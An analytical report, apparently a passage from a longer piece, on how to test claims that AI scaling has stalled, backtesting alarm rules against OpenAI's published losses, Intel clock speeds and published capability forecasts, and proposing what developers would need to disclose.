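An S-curve of the kind Khatri and colleagues used, starting at 15 percent with a ceiling of 55 percent, fits the three small runs as well as the straight line does. It predicts just under 50 percent at 10^25 FLOP. If that curve were the reference, a model that leveled off at 55 percent would be on trend and could never be called saturated. The developers therefore use the straight line in their claim and publish the S-curve beside it as a competing prediction.

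A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million hours on H100 chips, or three days on 100,000 of them, if the chips worked as efficiently as in pretraining. Reinforcement learning is usually less efficient, so the run might take a week or two. Leading companies can afford such a run, which would be about a hundred times the size of the longest one that Khatri and colleagues published. If the largest run is only three or five times the size of the one before it, its score doesn't test the claim of exhaustion.

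Half the predicted gain in log-odds corresponds to a score of about 48 percent. With a two-point allowance for measurement error and differences between runs, a score of 46 percent or less supports the claim, a score of 50 percent or more means it should be withdrawn, and anything in between is undecided. The S-curve's prediction falls just inside the undecided range, so the tenfold rule can detect a sudden loss of returns but not a gradual approach to a ceiling. To detect a gradual approach, the developers would need a second tenfold increase, to 10^26 FLOP, where the line predicts 65 percent and the S-curve predicts 53 percent.

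The second developer runs the same test with a different base model and different training problems, and compares the result with its own reference curve. If only one developer's result falls short of its curve, the finding of exhaustion applies to that developer's recipe, not to the axis.

Both have until March 31, 2027, to publish their recipes, curves and thresholds, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the test, a short code that lets others check later whether the problems were changed. They publish the results by the end of that year. If a safety pause or a limit on training prevents the large runs, the claim expires untested, and anyone who still believes it has to register it again with new dates.

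That is also the most likely outcome, because leading companies keep their reinforcement learning compute secret and have no obvious reason to start with an experiment that might embarrass them. A university group could run the same test at a hundredth of the scale, using around 100,000 GPU-hours in total and 10^23 FLOP for the largest run. The result would hold only for runs of that size, but it would show whether 4,000 problems and a two-point allowance are enough to get a clear answer.

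## Testing the criteria against later results

Several of the thresholds proposed above, such as the tenfold increase and the half-sized gain, are educated guesses. A backtest can show how well a rule built on them works by applying it at past dates, using only the data available at the time, and counting how often it would have been right.

### The steps of a backtest

1. Write down the whole rule, including the yardstick, the threshold and how long to wait before calling an alarm false.
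2. Pick a past date and set aside everything that people learned later, including later corrections to old figures.
3. Apply the rule and record the verdict: an alarm, no alarm, or "untested".
4. Move forward, say by a month, and repeat. An alarm that lasts several months counts once.
5. After the waiting period, compare each verdict with what happened.
6. Count the false alarms, where improvement resumed, and the misses, where improvement ended and no alarm came. For each real ending that the rule caught, record the delay.

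Making a rule more cautious reduces false alarms, but the rule then detects exhaustion late or misses it. A backtest can measure this trade-off but can't remove it.

### A simple rule and OpenAI's losses

The first rule, Rule A, triggers an alarm that pretraining has stalled if the lowest loss among a company's released models has fallen by less than 0.01 in twelve months. That threshold is a little under half the pace of 0.022 a year that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's losses before 2026. An alarm is false if it lifts within 24 months. The checks run at the end of each month, starting in March 2023, a year after GPT-3.5 appeared by Epoch AI's dating.

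The first alarm comes in March 2024, when GPT-4 is a year old and its loss of 0.91 is still the best, so the best loss has not fallen in twelve months. GPT-4o lowers it to 0.904 in May, which is not enough to end the alarm. The alarm lasts until the end of February 2025, when GPT-4.5 lowers the best loss to 0.876.

The second alarm came in February 2026, because the models of early 2026, with a loss of about 0.87, were only about 0.006 better than GPT-4.5, the new baseline. The alarm would end when OpenAI released a model at 0.866 or below. GPT-5.5 probably didn't reach that, because thezvi puts its loss close to GPT-4.5's. GPT-5.6 Sol would have, since Microsoft's AI chief placed it in the same range as his own company's model, which has a loss of 0.819. GPT-6.2 Astra ended the alarm by November at the latest, with a loss 0.115 below the best of a year earlier, so both alarms were false.

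Both alarms also started exactly a year after a record-setting release. A 12-month window guarantees an alarm whenever a company takes more than a year to release a better base model, whatever the reason. A 24-month window with a threshold of 0.02 would have given no alarm in this period.

Small changes to the rule or the data matter just as much:

| Change | First alarm | Second alarm |
|---|---|---|
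| None | March 2024 to February 2025 | February 2026 until later that year |
| Threshold of 0.005 | March to May 2024 | None |
| Threshold of 0.03 | March 2024 to February 2025 | May 2025 until some time in 2026 |
| Early 2026 loss of 0.865 instead of 0.870 | March 2024 to February 2025 | None |
| 3 percent tokenizer correction | March to May 2024 | February 2026 until later that year |

Using the latest large model instead of the best one would also change the result. The alarm would return in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 on a weaker base model than GPT-4.5's, and would last about a year. Both versions are reasonable readings of "stalled".

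This backtest also doesn't follow its own second step. OpenAI didn't publish the losses until November 2026, so nobody outside the company could have applied Rule A in 2024. OpenAI reports the losses on its current main evaluation dataset, so it may have been looking at different numbers in 2024.

A similar rule for Epoch AI's capabilities index would give an alarm when the record rises by less than 4 points in twelve months, about half the pace before 2024. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, and no later model has led for much more than three months. At the end of March 2024 the record was only 0.8 points above GPT-4's score, so this rule also gives an alarm, which lasts until Gemini 1.5 Pro reaches 132.3 in May. Epoch AI's fitted trend rises almost twice as fast after April 8, 2024, about a week after the alarm began. A forecaster who trusted the alarm would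 have predicted stagnation just before progress sped up.

### Requiring more compute

Rule B keeps Rule A's threshold but also requires the company to have released a model trained with at least ten times the pretraining compute of the model that held the record twelve months earlier. If it hasn't, the verdict is "untested". If the compute is unknown and nobody can estimate it closely enough, there is no verdict.

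| Check | Fall in best loss | Rule A | Compute | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.080 | No alarm | About tenfold, by rule of thumb | Not stalled |
| March 2024 | 0 | Stalled | No sign of a tenfold run | Untested |
| May 2024 | 0.006 | Stalled | Unpublished, very probably less than tenfold | Untested |
| February 2025 | 0.034 | No alarm | About tenfold, by rule of thumb | Not stalled |
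| February 2026 | About 0.006 | Stalled | Unpublished, very probably less than tenfold | Untested |
| November 2026 | 0.115 | No alarm | Unpublished | No verdict |

Under the criteria, both false alarms become "untested", though this takes some inference. In the spring of 2024 the largest chip clusters were still too small to finish a tenfold run quickly, and OpenAI priced GPT-4o as an ordinary product. The evidence for 2026 is better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training for a smaller model. Ten times GPT-4.5's compute would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to occupy 100,000 H100s for 19 months. OpenAI is very unlikely to have finished such a run by February 2026.

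The missing compute figures matter more in February 2025, because GPT-4.5 is the only real test in the series after GPT-4. The estimate that it used ten times GPT-4's compute is only Karpathy's rule of thumb. The Algorithmic Bridge repeats a guess that GPT-4.5 has a trillion active parameters (those it uses for each token). With 20 training tokens per active parameter, training would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, only six times GPT-4's compute, and Rule B's verdict would change to "untested". With 33 tokens per active parameter, it would have taken ten times GPT-4's compute. Outsiders don't know how many tokens OpenAI used.

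By November 2026 the loss has clearly fallen, so pretraining as a whole hasn't stalled. But Rule B is meant to test whether more compute still helps, and without a compute figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, we can't rule out that the whole improvement came from better methods.

Rule B is also more lenient than the seven criteria, since a fall of 0.01 after a tenfold increase would pass. The criteria compare the fall with a prediction. GPT-4.5's fall of 0.034 was 46 to 61 percent of the prediction, depending on the loss floor. That range includes values below and above half, so the verdict is "undecided". After the tokenizer correction, the range is 82 to 105 percent, and the verdict is that pretraining was not saturated.

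### The same rules on clock speed

A useful rule must also raise an alarm when a trend really ends. The top speed of Intel's processors grew by about 33 percent a year between 1985 and 2004. Half that rate on a logarithmic scale is about 15 percent, so the equivalent of Rule A raises an alarm when the top speed grows by less than 15 percent in a year.

The simple rule triggers an alarm by the end of 2005 at the latest, after Intel had already dropped its 4-gigahertz chip. The alarm was correct, because even 6 gigahertz, the top of today's range, is only 58 percent above the 3.8 gigahertz of 2004. At the old pace, that increase would have taken less than two years. The rule detected a real ending about a year late.

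Rule B would have taken much longer. The input was miniaturization, which doubled the number of transistors in a given area about every two years. A tenfold increase takes between six and seven years at that rate, so the verdict would have been "untested" until about 2011, long after chip designers and investors needed to know.

The tenfold requirement exists because benchmark scores are noisy. Clock speed could be judged over a smaller step, because one generation of transistor shrinking should have raised it by 40 percent and a failure to rise at all would have been obvious. The required increase should therefore depend on how precisely the metric can be measured. Loss is closer to clock speed than to a benchmark score. Starting from GPT-4, a threefold increase in compute should lower the loss by roughly 0.03, and OpenAI reports differences of 0.002. If a company kept the same recipe, tokenizer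 and test set, a threefold increase might be enough for a claim about loss, while a claim about benchmark scores would still need a tenfold increase.

### Published backtests of capability forecasts

Researchers have backtested forecasts of AI progress, but not rules for declaring an axis exhausted. The errors in those forecasts indicate how large a shortfall must be to be meaningful.

Apollo Research's 2025 paper by Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores. Two predict a score directly from a model's release date or training compute. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena or PC-1, the single number that best summarizes a model's results across many benchmarks. PC-1 accounts for about 80 percent of the differences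 between models.

The team sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups of roughly equal size. It fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. This procedure, called an expanding window, keeps later models out of each forecast. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points, over six benchmarks:

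| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used the release date, not compute. Release date is a proxy for everything that improves over time, including algorithms and budgets, so forecasts based on it can be accurate without showing which input is responsible. A claim about one axis has to rely on the forecasts based on compute, which have larger errors.

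Errors of 8 to 12 points are also too large to test most claims of exhaustion. In the reinforcement learning example above, the predicted gain was 12 points and the test was for a shortfall of about half that. A forecast built from many companies' models could easily miss by 6 points even if the axis were not exhausted. This is a strong reason to derive the reference curve from one developer's own smaller runs.

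The backtest's designers acknowledge some weaknesses. Few models are at the frontier at any time, and some test periods covered only two months, so the results provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year or more ahead. The comparison also has no naive baseline, such as predicting that the best score won't change, which makes it hard to judge how good an error of 8 points is.

Pimpale and colleagues applied the second-best method, which predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo, to three agent benchmarks outside the backtest. They chose it because Elo ratings were available for nearly all leading models. For January 2026, they predicted a score of 87 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with the best available software around the model, and 54 percent with a simple setup. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the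 AI benchmark game* gives 80 percent for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Other systems may have scored higher, and OpenAI's setup may not match those behind the forecast, but the 7-point gap from the higher prediction is within the method's usual error.

The forecast was too high, although the team had warned that it might be too low because it ignored reasoning models. The fitted curve assumed that a perfect score was possible, but some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. The real ceiling is probably lower, which would make any forecast near the top too high, so the gap is not clear evidence of a slowdown.

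The uncertainty in the forecasts grows quickly. The team's central estimate for reaching 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Its central estimate for matching human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so no result in 2027 could contradict that forecast.

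### A backtest of the best score for a given amount of compute

Zhang and colleagues backtested their curves of the best score for a given amount of pretraining compute. They divided models into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three lasted three months each, up to March 2025. They then checked the curve from each period against the models of the next.

Their comparison of curve shapes illustrates why later data matter. The calibration error below is the average difference, in percentage points, between the share of models under the curve and the intended 98 percent:

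| Method | Same period | Next period |
|---|---|---|
| One constant, ignoring compute | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Separate constant for each range of compute | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| S-curve | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The separate constants fit the data from their own period slightly better than the S-curve did, but predicted the next period less accurately. Someone who chose a reference curve by its fit to past data would have picked the worse predictor.

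The curve held steady on four benchmarks, which test difficult reasoning, graduate-level science, multistep stories and broad professional knowledge. Models scored above the curve in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some tasks have a fairly fixed ceiling for a given amount of compute, while on others the ceiling rises as methods improve.

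The curve is stable in the sense that newer methods did not get much more out of the same amount of compute. It still rises as compute increases, so it isn't evidence that pretraining was saturated.

The check is also much better at detecting an advance than a decline. Suppose 400 new models fall within the range of the curve, so that eight of them, or 2 percent, should score above it. If 20 do, the share below is 95 percent, and the error of 3 points shows progress. If none do, the share below is 100 percent, and the error is only 2 points. That is the largest error a decline can produce, and it is still within the 2-point band that counts as stable. A backtest of exhaustion should therefore also measure how far below the curve the best new models are.

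The leaderboard that supplied most of the data closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues have since evaluated about 2,400 more models themselves, released up to March 2026. For mathematics, they compare models built on older base models with those from new families, which helps show whether progress came from new pretraining or from better use of existing base models. They also found a way to choose which models to evaluate that recovers nearly the same curve with about 20 percent of the evaluation budget, and on some benchmarks with as little as 5 percent. This means a university group could repeat the check every few months.

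### Scoring forecasts that give a probability

An alarm is either on or off, but a careful forecaster gives a probability. The Brier score measures how good such forecasts are. For one question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The squaring punishes confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 60 percent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.36, and one of 90 percent scores 0.81.

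Rule A can serve as the example. Suppose a forecaster trusts it and, at the end of each March, gives a 90 percent chance of a stall over the next twelve months if the alarm is on and 10 percent if it is off. A stall again means a fall of less than 0.01 in OpenAI's best loss. Assuming that no model much below 0.87 came out before April 2026, the results are:

| End of March | Alarm | Forecast of a stall | Stall in the next twelve months? | Brier score |
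|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Off | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| 2024 | On | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 2025 | Off | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| 2026 | On | 90% | No | 0.81 |

The forecaster is wrong every time and would have done far better by tossing a coin. OpenAI's better base models came roughly every other year in this period, so a year without one was followed by a year with one. Predicting the opposite of Rule A would have been almost perfect, but four observations are too few to justify that rule either. With checks at the end of February, starting in 2024, the forecaster is right in one year of three and has an average score of 0.54. A good backtest reports how much the score depends on arbitrary choices such as the check date.

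Rule B's Brier score should come with the share of checks at which the rule gave a forecast. It gives none when the verdict is "untested", and a forecaster who answers only easy questions can get an excellent Brier score.

Public forecasting sites could supply probabilities to score, but their best-known questions are about abilities rather than returns to an input. On Metaculus, forecasters gave AI a 17 percent chance of passing Marcus and Brundage's ten-task test by the end of 2027. That forecast will score 0.03 if AI fails and 0.69 if it passes, but neither score will help determine whether a particular axis was saturated. There are no old forecasts to go with the loss figures either. thezvi quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

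A forecaster could usefully ask about a slowdown, "Will the lowest loss among OpenAI's released models, on the test set of November 2026, fall by less than 0.03 between December 1, 2026, and December 1, 2027?" The question would need to be canceled if OpenAI stops publishing or accepts a limit on its losses. A second question could be whether OpenAI will disclose a tenfold increase in compute over the same period. Together, the two questions would distinguish forecasts of a stall from forecasts of a pause.

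### Few cases, and hindsight

On OpenAI's losses and Intel's clock speeds, Rule A gave three alarms, and one was right. The alarms aren't independent, since two came from the same company and depend on the same test files. Even if they were, one correct alarm in three would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1 to 91 percent. Checking every month produces 45 verdicts on OpenAI's losses, but the best loss used in those checks comes from only a handful of base models, so the extra checks add little evidence.

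Anthropic's losses add a little evidence. They fell by about 0.02 a year before 2026, close to OpenAI's earlier pace, so the same threshold is reasonable even though the test data differ. On the values reported from Kaplan's charts, Rule A gives no alarm before June 2025. The next reported value after Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from April 2026, so the results for the months in between depend on models whose losses are missing.

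Another problem is that the cases were selected for their outcomes. Clock speed is in the sample because its growth is well known to have ended, and OpenAI's losses are there because the company published them after a large improvement. A fairer sample would use a criterion that ignores the outcome, such as including every technical measure with at least ten years of steady growth and public data. It would include forgotten cases in which growth paused for two years and resumed, and others, like aircraft speed, in which it stopped.

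The proportion of axes that end also affects how much to trust an alarm. Suppose 5 axes in 100 end in a given year, and a rule catches 90 percent of endings but gives a false alarm for 10 percent of the other axes. On average, it will produce 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms will be right. In a backtest with equal numbers of endings and survivals, 90 percent of the same rule's alarms would be right.

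Hindsight also affects the rules. The 24-month window with a threshold of 0.02 makes no errors on OpenAI's losses because it was chosen after looking at them. Whoever proposed the tenfold requirement also knew that large improvements had followed GPT-4.5. The usual remedy is to set the thresholds on some cases and test them on others, but with so few cases it is better to fix the rules now and apply them to 2027 and 2028.

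The waiting period can also decide the result. Rule A's first alarm lifted after eleven months, so a tester who waited six would have counted it as correct. Waiting 24 months avoids that mistake, but then an alarm from late 2026 can't be counted as correct until late 2028. Until then, the tester should list it as open, because counting it as correct would favor pessimists and dropping it would favor optimists. Even 24 months may be too short for hardware, because a new data center can take four or five years to build.

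### What developers would have to publish

Rule B gives "no verdict" because the figure for pretraining compute is missing. A company would not need to disclose the absolute amount to allow a verdict. It would be enough to state that a model used at least ten times the physical compute of its predecessor and to list the compute for synthetic training text separately.

Testing the seven criteria would require companies to publish more data. For each base model, a company would have to report the loss in bits per byte on an unchanged test set, the date training finished, and any pause or limit that affected the run. The most valuable additions would be the losses of its smaller runs and the prediction it made before the large one, since that prediction is the reference curve. Without it, outsiders have to reconstruct the curve from two or three finished models, as with GPT-4.5.

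Companies have reasons to refuse. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying that details of what drives the company's progress are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi adds a legal obstacle, which is that Anthropic was in the quiet period after its stock-market listing until December 14, and investors could ask why a loss figure had not been in its filing. He expected the company to wait until then, but Kaplan published the losses on December 4.

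Outside auditors could apply Rule B to companies' confidential compute figures every quarter and publish only the result. Kaplan recommends stationing such auditors inside the companies, according to IT之家.

Backtests have the advantage of using old data. Competitors would learn little about how to build a model in 2027 from the compute behind GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. A rule requiring companies to publish compute and loss two years after a model's release would therefore protect most of their current secrets. It would already cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and from the end of February 2027 it would cover GPT-4.5, the only model whose figures could settle the 2024 dispute.
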